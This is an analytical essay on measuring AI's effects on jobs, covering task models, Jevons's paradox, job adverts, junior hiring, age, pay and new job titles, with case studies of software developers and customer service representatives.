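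The argument uses a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which every task has to go well for the result to be worth anything, as with a cook following a recipe. The value of the output is the product of the tasks' qualities. Suppose a job has four tasks, each taking ten hours and done at a quality of 1, so that output is also 1. Software takes over one task, and the worker spreads the forty hours over the other three, raising the quality of each to 1.33 and their product to about 2.4. Output then rises as long as the software's quality is above about 0.42, less than half the worker's quality on that task.

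Partial automation can make a worker much more productive, but whether the employer then needs more workers or fewer depends on the elasticity of demand. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If people want no more calculators than before, nine of the ten lose their jobs.

The number of tasks in a job also matters because fitting AI into a company is expensive, and the company saves a whole salary only when it automates the last task a person still does. If the work costs $10 million, the company gets more for its money from a job with one task left than from a job with twenty. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants score much higher on measures of exposure to AI. About three million Americans drive trucks, and most of a long-haul driver's work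 is one task.

This resembles the argument that concentrated exposure protects a job, but it adds a limit to that protection. A reader commenting on Imas's article goes further, arguing that if firms wait until one task remains before investing, workers will become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs. In that case, rising pay in an occupation with most of its tasks automated would be weak evidence that its jobs are safe.

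Imas's count, like any inventory of tasks, depends on how finely the analyst divides the job, so driving could be one task or twenty. Tellers also fit the theory poorly. By 2010 their work had broadened from handling cash to selling and advising, which should have made them safer, yet banks came to need fewer tellers without having to automate those tasks.

Schickling, chief economist at the investment company Vanguard, argues that AI is still in its "ATM phase", because employment in highly exposed occupations has kept pace with employment in others. That may be right, but steady employment cannot establish it, since teller numbers were steady both in the cash-machine years and in 2010, when the next phase had begun. A better test would be to measure each year the share of clients who complete a whole errand, such as filing a tax return or drawing up a lease, without contacting the profession.

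### The trouble with Jevons's paradox

People who expect AI to enlarge the professions often cite William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports a version of this argument from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. He expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to create more firms and jobs, and calls this the "Jevons employment effect".

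The rise in use that Jevons described happens only when demand is elastic enough, though calling it a paradox or an effect makes it sound like a general tendency of efficiency. Demand must be more elastic to preserve jobs than to increase coal use. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending on legal services rises as they get cheaper, but if lawyers' pay is 40% of the price, that elasticity is not enough to keep all the lawyers employed. The industry can grow in sales, and even in the number of firms, while the occupation shrinks.

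Angelo raises the related objection that cheap steam power created new uses for coal, while nobody knows how much unmet demand there is for legal memos and financial models. Slok's evidence does not measure that demand. Slok credits falling youth unemployment partly to graduates who start their own companies, which does not show whether law firms or accountants are hiring more juniors.

The comparison with coal also assumes that the process still needs labour, as a better steam engine still needed coal. Software that drafts a contract, checks it and sends it to the client uses computing power instead of a lawyer's hours, so a boom in cheap contracts would raise demand for data centres. Bessen makes the same point about complete automation: once it happens, the elasticity of demand no longer affects the number of jobs. Anyone citing Jevons for a particular profession should therefore be able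 to give three numbers: the hours of that profession's work still needed for each unit, the share of the price that pays for those hours, and the measured response of customers to a price cut. For bank branches in 2005, the first was falling, the second was small, and nobody had measured the third.

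## Reading hiring, pay and age

Few analysts can measure how customers will respond to a lower price, but employers' response to a new tool shows up in records within months. The useful records cover job adverts, entry-level hiring, workers' ages, pay, headcount and new job titles. These tend to change in roughly that order, because the easiest way for an employer to shrink a team is to stop replacing people who leave.

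An invented occupation shows the gaps between them. It has 10,000 workers, 250 of each age from 22 to 61. Each year 250 people retire and 250 join at age 22. Workers under 30 earn $50,000 and everyone else earns $100,000. Employers then halve hiring, but dismiss nobody and don't change the pay scale.

| Years since the cut | Hires that year | Workers aged 22–25 | Average age | Headcount | Average pay |
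|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 250 | 1,000 | 41.5 | 10,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 | 125 | 875 | 41.7 | 9,875 | $90,506 |
| 2 | 125 | 750 | 42.0 | 9,750 | $91,026 |
| 4 | 125 | 500 | 42.4 | 9,500 | $92,105 |

After two years the youngest group has shrunk by a quarter but total headcount by only 2.5%, a drop that a household survey could easily miss. The pattern is less clear in real occupations, because people also join and leave in mid-career.

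### Job adverts

A job advert shows that an employer wants to hire, usually weeks or months before anyone starts work. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (September 2026), Dodini and Smith, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examined millions of Texas adverts that the data company Lightcast had gathered from job boards and company websites. They rated each occupation by the share of its tasks that people already use Anthropic's Claude to automate, and compared occupations within the same industry before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

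Where two occupations differed by ten percentage points in that share, adverts for the more exposed one had fallen 5% relative to the other by the end of 2023, and about 8% by early 2025. Among firms that advertised throughout the period, Dodini and Smith found that the more exposed ones cut their adverts by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. New firms that start out with AI and a small staff therefore cannot explain most of the decline.

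Ten points is a wide gap, since Claude users automate less than 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. Dodini and Smith put the loss across all Texas adverts at 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

The lead over hiring is probably less than a year. But some of the Texas decline during 2023 probably had a cause other than AI, because only 40% of firms in the Dallas Fed's survey used AI even in the spring of 2024, compared with two-thirds two years later.

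Online job adverts cover some work poorly, including farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. They are also mostly for junior jobs. In the Texas data, fewer than half of typical adverts require more than two years' experience, and very few require more than five, so a fall in the total is weak evidence about demand for senior staff. AI may also make adverts so easy to write that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling, which would hide a fall in demand.

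Firms may cut freelancers before they cut recruitment, since ending a contract is easier than changing a hiring plan. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) follows firms that bought work through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, using records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Three years later, more than half of those firms spent nothing on those sites. Among the heaviest buyers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with only three cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

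Stevens interprets this as firms replacing freelancers with cheaper AI, but firms chosen for buying freelance work in one period will often have finished their projects by a later one. The heaviest buyers' spending was also already falling before ChatGPT. Total spending on the sites began to shrink only in 2024, so the evidence that freelancers lose work first is weak. A firm can get much more reliable evidence from its own invoices.

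### Entry-level hiring

The most closely watched evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could do or speed up each task.

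Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

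The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas layoffs would have raised it. According to Davis, another Dallas Fed economist, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) similarly finds that employment among workers under 25 fell because newcomers struggled to find work, not because of dismissals.

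The hiring gap has been widening for years, yet total employment in the most exposed occupations at these firms was still about 4% higher in June 2026 than in November 2022. If the gap is an early sign that total employment will fall, it appears years ahead, but nobody knows yet whether that fall will come.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked the gap to how people use AI, using Anthropic's usage records to see which occupations' tasks people mostly hand over to Claude and which they mostly work through with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Working through tasks with Claude was associated with slightly more employment for workers over 40 and had no clear relation to young workers' jobs. Across many occupations,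 then, the usage labels seem to be somewhat informative about hiring.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Critics have offered several other reasons why employers stopped hiring young people for these jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work may make juniors harder to train and so less attractive to hire. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less well prepared.

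Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms they could follow from 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Occupations' sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
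| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected office work. Over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it slightly.

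The remote-work argument is less settled. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, summarises a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring shrank sharply, often to nothing, once they allowed for remote work. They used online professional profiles and job adverts, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted fewer junior hires. Until someone establishes which data are misleading, remote work remains a serious rival explanation.

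Controlling for education cuts the gap roughly in half, but this is hard to interpret. Occupations with many graduates may have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. But language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. If AI is especially able to do graduates' work, controlling for education removes part of the effect we want to measure.

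The pandemic boom also makes the later decline harder to interpret. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the early pandemic, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

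Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply to critics, that part of the early decline was probably not due to AI. When they compared young workers in different occupations at the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects a whole firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. A decline in 2024 is more believable as an effect of AI than one in late 2022, when hardly any firm had used a chatbot. But these within-firm estimates changed more than the others when the economists improved their data in 2026. Earlier versions of the study used them as the headline result (13%, then 16%), while the latest version uses the simple shortfall, so its 19% is not directly comparable.

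Gan found an older trend that could produce similar figures. Gan scored 19,265 official task descriptions by how much each involves producing a first version of something, such as a draft or an estimate, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more first-version work grew more slowly in every period Gan checked since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Most of the difference was between broad families of occupations. As with the spreadsheet, starting the baseline well before the tool appeared helps avoid attributing an older decline to AI.

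The payroll sample also doesn't fully represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey explain part of the difference.

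There is good evidence that offices in finance, law, media and technology have cut junior hiring in exposed occupations. Junior hiring in these occupations has probably fallen across the whole economy too, but the size of the drop is uncertain, and AI's share of the cause is even less certain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll series every month, so analysts can check whether the gap is still growing.

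### Did the firms that adopted AI cut their hiring?

If AI is causing the decline in junior jobs, firms that use it should be cutting those jobs faster than firms that don't. ADP's records don't include firms' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make that comparison directly. They found the sharpest decline in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

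Danish data allow a better test. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and journalists. Statistics Denmark matched their answers to official records of each worker's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workers who took up chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after the tools arrived, and did the same for workplaces.

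Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study found no effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. The study also found no effect among daily chatbot users or within any of the eleven occupations.

Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where employers had also paid for their own version and trained staff to use it. Something other than AI therefore probably caused the Danish decline.

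Two weaknesses in the comparison make that conclusion less secure. First, it compares workplaces with some AI use to workplaces with more, which makes any effect harder to see. At workplaces without any AI policy, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. At the most active workplaces, 93% had used one, but only 28% did so daily. Second, employers may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have bought it yet, and such a freeze would affect both groups.

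American evidence on adopting firms differs. According to Gan's summary, Hosseini and Lichtinger tracked the résumés of about 65 million workers and identified firms that had advertised for people to build generative AI into their operations. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms because they slowed hiring. Such firms are probably far more committed to AI than a Danish office that encourages chatbot use. They may also have been planning to reorganise anyway, in which case the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

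The Danish records end in December 2024, soon after the American decline first became clear within firms. They are strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots changed little for people already in work, but they don't cover 2025 and 2026, when the American gap kept growing and firms began to use agents.

### The age of the workforce

Older workers have good reason to stay in a shrinking occupation, because much of what they know is useful only there. Young people have good reason not to enter it, and employers hire fewer of them. In *This Job is "Getting Old"*, Autor and Dorn (2009) used American census data on 330 occupations from 1980 to 2005 to test whether shrinking occupations therefore grow older.

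The average worker's age rose by about 3.3 years over the period because the large baby-boom generation was growing older. For each percentage point that an occupation lost as a share of all jobs, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years, and its share of workers under 30 fell by an extra 2.7 percentage points. Occupations heavy in routine tasks in 1980 also aged faster, by about half a year for each standard deviation in routine-task intensity, even among occupations whose share of jobs had changed by the same amount.

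One percentage point of all jobs is a very large loss. With 330 occupations, the average one has only about 0.3% of employment, so even losing it completely would add less than a quarter of a year on this estimate. Differences between occupations were far larger, with a standard deviation of about two years. An analyst can therefore use the relationship to predict the direction of change, but not to judge how much ageing in a small profession should cause alarm.

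The study also doesn't establish that ageing comes before a fall in employment, since Autor and Dorn measured both over the same 25 years. The case for ageing as an early sign therefore has to rest on the mechanism. In the invented occupation above, two years of reduced hiring adds only half a year to the average age but cuts the number of workers aged 22 to 25 by a quarter. Counting the youngest workers is therefore a better early check than tracking the average. Age is more useful where no hiring records exist, since a census or professional register usually includes dates of birth.

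An occupation's average age can also rise because its members retire later. Mohnen (2019) compared American commuting areas between 1980 and 2017 and found that where fewer older workers retired, young people held a smaller share of high-skill jobs and a larger share of low-skill ones. If the number of workers over 60 is rising while total headcount is steady, late retirement is a likelier cause than falling demand. Longer training also raises the average age without any fall in demand, for example when people qualify at 28 instead of 24.

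The consequences of an ageing profession for a student depend on what other jobs are available. Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets and found that where routine jobs declined most, young people with some college education moved into both better-paid and worse-paid work, while older workers and those without college mostly moved into worse-paid work. So far in the AI period, growth in less exposed jobs has not quite made up for young workers' losses in more exposed ones. In the ADP firms, total employment at ages 22 to 25 was 1.9% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown.

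### Pay

Falling demand should lower both employment and pay, while the expertise account of clerks' pay predicts fewer jobs at higher pay. Looking at employment and pay together should show which has happened.

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Dallas Fed, February 2026) makes this comparison for the period since autumn 2022. The last column below shows the change in total pay, calculated by multiplying the first two changes. Pay figures are not adjusted for inflation.

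| Industries (US) | Employment | Average weekly pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.5% | +7.5% | +10.2% |
| Tenth most exposed to AI | −1% | +8.5% | +7.4% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% | +10.9% |

If AI were only replacing workers, Davis argues, pay in the exposed industries should have lagged as well. Davis proposes that AI replaces newcomers' textbook knowledge and makes experienced workers' practical knowledge more valuable, so employers hire fewer juniors and pay seniors more.

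But average pay also rises when junior staff make up a smaller share of the workforce. In the invented occupation at the start, halving recruitment for four years raised average pay by 2.3%, although the pay scale never changed. If every worker had also taken a 1% pay cut, the average would still have risen by 1.3%, and someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that employers were competing for scarce staff.

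The same arithmetic can account for the Dallas figures. Employment in the most exposed industries finished 3.5 points behind national employment. If a fifth of their workers are juniors on half of senior pay, as in the example, and the entire shortfall is juniors whom employers didn't hire, that alone would raise average pay by about 1.6%, more than these industries' one-point lead over the national average. The true mix of junior and senior pay will differ, but the lead is too small to count as evidence that AI has raised anyone's pay.

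Davis also looked at 205 occupations separately and found no relation between exposure to AI and pay growth. A pattern appeared only when Davis accounted for the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners. Experienced workers earn 40% more in the median occupation, and the gap ranges from less than 10% for fast-food cooks to more than 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters. For an occupation with no gap, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with annual pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. For the occupations with the largest gaps, it was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher.

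That fits Davis's explanation, but a loss of junior workers could produce the same pattern. Losing beginners raises average pay considerably if they earn half as much as veterans, but barely changes it if they earn nearly as much. An occupation with a large pay gap would therefore show faster average pay growth even if AI had not benefited experienced workers.

Following the same people avoids most of this problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among workers who stayed at the same firm throughout, base pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at every age. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relation to exposure, while for older recruits it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small compared with the gap in young workers' employment, and neither juniors nor seniors have seen large changes in pay. But base pay leaves out bonuses,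 commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects.

This bias also occurs without AI. Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2024), in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality*, found that people who enter or leave an occupation earn less than those who stay, in every occupation they studied. Growing occupations therefore take in many low earners, and shrinking ones are left with high earners. About 40% of the effect comes from age, since newcomers and leavers have had less time to build skill. After correcting for the bias, they found that pay for a given amount of skill rose in growing occupations, a pattern that ordinary averages had hidden.

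Even corrected pay can be slow to reflect a fall in demand, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and often keep starting salaries steady too. For years, the fall may appear only as unfilled vacancies, so pay is not a reliable early signal. Steady pay with falling junior hiring could mean that demand has dropped and pay has yet to adjust, or that AI has lowered demand for juniors while raising it for seniors.

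An analyst can track starting pay separately from the pay of people who were already in the job a year earlier. If both fall behind pay in similar occupations, demand has probably weakened. If starting pay falls behind but experienced workers' pay moves ahead, the tool is probably helping experienced workers and hurting recruits. Neither pattern is proof that AI is the cause, because a recession or a law can also shift demand.

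### Headcount

Headcount gives no early warning because it is the quantity most people want to forecast. By the time it clearly falls, employers have usually been hiring less for several years. In the ADP firms, employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of total employment, so even a steep fall among them barely changes it.

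A recession or a new system of job titles can cause a false alarm, as happened with drafters and accountants. Data that cover only surviving firms can make employment look healthier than it is. The ADP sample, for example, includes only firms that stayed in business and stayed with ADP for the whole period, and such firms grow faster than the average employer.

### New job titles

Five of these records mainly warn of decline, but new job titles are a sign that an occupation is gaining work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) collected new titles from an internal US Census Bureau handbook. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each description in an index of about 35,000 titles to find the right official occupation. When clerks keep meeting a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether to add it. Autor and colleagues compared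 editions from 1930 to 2018 and discarded rewordings, so they could tell when each kind of work emerged. "Fingernail technician" appeared in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

An estimated 74% of professionals in 2018 had job titles added since 1940, compared with 46% of production workers. Before 1980, new titles were common in middle-paid clerical and factory jobs. Since then, they have appeared mostly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

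To explain where new titles appear, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1940 to 2018 with the census titles and the government's task lists for each occupation. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it was close to the census titles, which mostly describe what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it was close to the task lists, which describe what workers do. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails augments beauticians, while one for an automatic mail-processing machine automates mail handlers. They kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

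| 10% more patents that | New job titles over a decade | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|
| Augment the occupation | +1.9% | +0.15% |
| Automate the occupation | no clear effect | −0.23% |

Each row holds the other kind of patent constant, which matters because occupations with many patents of one kind usually have many of the other. The correlation between the two across occupations was 0.67 after 1980. An analyst who counted all the patents linked to an occupation, without separating the two kinds, would learn little about whether its jobs were safe.

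Growing demand might attract inventors and create new job titles at the same time. To guard against this, Autor and colleagues, much like Liu and colleagues, used only the patents they could predict from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results were similar. After adjusting pay for workers' age, schooling, race and sex, they also found that augmenting patents raised an occupation's total pay slightly more than its employment. This suggests that demand had grown and not just the supply of workers, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

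The number of new job titles also depends on demand unrelated to inventions. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports gained about 18% fewer new titles for each standard deviation of exposure. Those serving growing age groups, such as children or retired people, gained about 16% more. A burst of new titles is therefore good evidence of growing demand but poor evidence that a particular tool caused it.

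The census index is close to useless as an early signal. Clerks add a title only after enough people use it, and "artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000, decades after the field began. The Census Bureau made few changes to the index between 2000 and 2010, so an analyst in those years would have seen almost no new work in any field. The link between augmenting patents and new titles was also about half as strong after 1980 as before.

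New tasks appear much sooner than new job titles. In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on tasks that did not exist before them, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did not. The tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for using AI. Some of that work may be temporary, and checking a machine's draft may need less training than writing one. To see whether such tasks are growing into jobs, an analyst can search job adverts for titles that no employer used two years earlier, discard those that only rename an old job, and count how many employers use each of the rest.

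## Trying the checks on past cases and on two jobs in 2026

The table below applies the checks to six occupations whose later history is known. It gives what each check would have shown within about ten years of the software's arrival. Bank tellers appear twice because mobile banking reached them decades after the cash machine. "Hold" means the evidence pointed to steady or growing employment, and "fall" means it pointed to shrinking employment.

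Records of junior hiring by occupation are scarce for these years, so the last column shows whether the occupation's share of all American jobs was rising or falling, as the nearest substitute. Official counts exist only for certain years, so the window for accountants, drafters and typists runs to 1995, somewhat longer than ten years.

| Occupation and software | What happened to jobs | Task inventory | Who uses the tool | Straight-through rate | Demand | Hiring (share of jobs) |
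|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, accounting packages (about 1990) | Fell | Fall: right | Hold: wrong | Hold: wrong | No reading | Fall: right |
| Accountants, spreadsheets (1979) | Grew | Hold: right | Hold: right | Hold: right | Hold: right | Surveys disagreed |
| Drafters, CAD on personal computers (1982) | Fell | Fall: right | Hold: wrong | Hold: wrong | Hold: wrong | Fall: right |
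| Designers, desktop publishing (mid-1980s) | Grew | Hold: right | Hold: right | Hold: right | No reading | Hold: right |
| Typists, personal computers (early 1980s) | Fell | Fall: right | Fall: right | Hold: wrong | No reading | Fall: right |
| Bank tellers, cash machines (1969) | Grew | Fall: wrong | Fall: wrong | Hold: right | Hold: right | Hold: right |
| Bank tellers, mobile banking (2007) | Fell | Hold: wrong | Fall: right | Fall: right | Fall: right | Fall: right |

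Two of the checks would have been wrong about bank tellers. The cash machine took over their main task and customers operated it themselves, which pointed to replacement, yet the number of tellers more than doubled in the 1970s. The check on who uses the tool would also have been wrong about drafters, but it would have pointed to expansion, because engineers took up CAD only later.

The straight-through rate pointed to steady jobs in six of the seven cases and was right only where the occupation survived. A person still drew every drawing and typed every letter, but that person was increasingly an engineer or a manager rather than a drafter or a typist. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe. The one rising rate, for banking errands that customers finished on a phone, was a good warning.

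Among the cases where each check gave a reading, the task inventory was right in five of seven, the check on users and the straight-through rate in four of seven each, demand in three of four, and the share of jobs in six of six. Five of seven is not impressive, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 23% of the time. The perfect score for share of jobs is less impressive than it looks, because a falling share is often the start of the decline that the analyst is trying to predict. This check would also have given a false alarm for accountants if it had used only the bureau's job count.

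Hindsight affects the scoring, because anyone who fills in such a table today knows how each case turned out. The drafters' task inventory is the clearest example. CAD sped up nearly everything a drafter did, which now looks like an obvious warning, but the bureau's forecasters had the same facts in 1985 and expected 13% more drafters. Scoring that entry as "hold" would reduce the task inventory to four right answers out of seven.

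The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember these occupations for the striking things that happened to them. The table leaves out the hundreds of occupations that took up new software and changed little, so it cannot show how often the checks raise false alarms. A fairer test would draw past occupations at random and have people who do not know the outcomes apply the checks to descriptions with names and dates removed.

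### Software developers

Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Earlier ratings judged two of the occupation's official tasks, training users and meeting with management, to be less exposed, but Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study for OpenAI, says AI can now do both in some formats. Exposure spread this evenly across tasks is a bad sign for jobs. According to Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, people still contribute by designing new products and verifying that the software matches the design.

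Developers mostly operate the tools themselves. At Anthropic, the share of employees' time spent managing AI agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's study of its own staff. Some work may also be moving to product managers, who decide what a program should do. This would resemble drafting, where the people who gave the instructions took over the work. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) counts more open product-manager posts at technology companies than at any time in nearly four years. Product managers' share of American hires in five core product roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. But companies would also need more product managers if they were launching more products.

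The share of software changes that go from request to release with no developer involved is hard to find, but the Korean summary gives some related figures. In Anthropic's research teams, interactive agents worked 19 hours for every hour employees worked, and engineers across the company each made 5.1 times as many commits (saved batches of changes to a program) as in December 2025. Colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But commits are a poor measure of finished work, since agents may split one job into many small commits. The 192 engineers who had adopted agents also chose when to start, which makes them hard to compare with the 74 who had not.

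The best evidence on demand comes from Bessen, who divided American software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew by about 9.3% a year. At those rates the country needs about 3% more developers each year:

1.093 ÷ 1.060 ≈ 1.03

Bessen published the figures in March 2026 and argued that a 50% gain in productivity would still add jobs, as larger gains had done over two decades. That may be true, but if other companies came close to a fivefold gain, and commits were a fair measure of it, customers would have to want nearly five times as much software to keep every developer busy.

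American job adverts for software developers have partly recovered. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, they have risen by almost 15% since Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, while all adverts fell by 7%. Developer adverts are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior posts accounted for 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026. In April, more than 47% of developer adverts mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026).

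Rachitsky found a weaker market at technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% in the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the peak in 2022. Rachitsky takes rising openings and falling hires as a sign that good engineers are getting harder to find. But the openings are worldwide and the hires are American. Hires also include people who change employers, so they can fall because fewer developers change jobs, even if the number of developers does not fall.

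Young developers have done much worse than experienced ones. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022, according to a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited in *A proposal* (2026), an essay on Seldo.com. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. But the company also tripled in size, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled even though their share fell by a third. For every 100 technical employees it had before, 21 of them junior, it would now have 300, 42 of them junior.

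Developers' pay shows no sign of weakness. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) described growth in advertised pay up to December 2025 as volatile but trending upwards.

The number of developers is at a record. Bessen reports 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. The bureau's job count is lower, at 1,717,800 in 2025, but it also rose from the year before. But the bureau now forecasts growth of 10% between 2025 and 2035, down from its previous forecast of 16% between 2024 and 2034, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still shows.

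### Customer service representatives

Customer service representatives answer questions, take orders, process payments and handle complaints. Most learn the job in two to four weeks, according to BLS's *Customer Service Representatives*. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly all of a remote representative's tasks, though many customers prefer to speak to a person. The bureau expects companies to keep their own staff mainly for complex requests, such as refunding an account or confirming insurance coverage.

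Software answers some of the questions that representatives used to handle, and customers deal with simpler matters themselves through apps and websites. No neighbouring occupation stands to gain much, apart from the people who run the systems.

Good figures for the unattended share are scarce. CareerExplorer's *Customer Service Representative* reports that AI handles two-thirds of support chats at Klarna, a payments company. That figure covers only one company, excludes phone calls, and may include chats that customers later had to take up with a person. It also overstates the labour saved if the software takes the simpler cases, as it does in lending.

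Rising demand would do little to protect support jobs. Customers do not usually pay for support calls, so they would not call more just because calls became cheaper to provide. Faster answers might lead more people to get in touch, but software would also handle the easiest of those extra questions.

The number of jobs fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, which used the bureau's survey of employers. The bureau's latest forecast has the number falling by 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, to 2,524,100. The loss in the latest measured year was therefore almost as large as the loss the bureau expects over a decade. The bureau may be right that the decline will slow, since a retail downturn or companies moving jobs abroad can make a single year unusually bad. But it also underestimated the decline of bookkeepers for years.

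A more dramatic claim about this occupation appears to mix two counts. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, by Lewis, who writes for a company that sells AI phone agents, cites a loss of more than 218,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025. Its 2025 figure, 2,595,750, matches the employer survey, but its 2024 figure appears to come from the bureau's larger forecasting count, which stood at about 2.81 million that year. Using the forecasting count for both years gives a loss of about 148,000. The title's claim still holds by a small margin, since the forecasting count for 2025 was 2,666,000, about 7,000 below what the bureau had expected for 2034.

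Adverts for customer service jobs are roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Adverts for developers are almost three times as far below theirs, yet employment of developers is at a record high while customer service representatives are losing jobs. An analyst who looked only at the level of adverts since 2020 would have wrongly concluded that developers were doing worse. Technology firms advertised so heavily in 2021 and 2022 that adverts for developers could fall a long way without employment falling.

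Forrester found that salary growth had stalled since May 2025. The median representative earned $21.53 an hour that month, compared with $24.51 for all workers. Junior hiring is a less useful check for this occupation than for developers, because someone who needs a month's training is a junior only briefly, so total hiring is the better measure.

### When employers blame AI for job cuts

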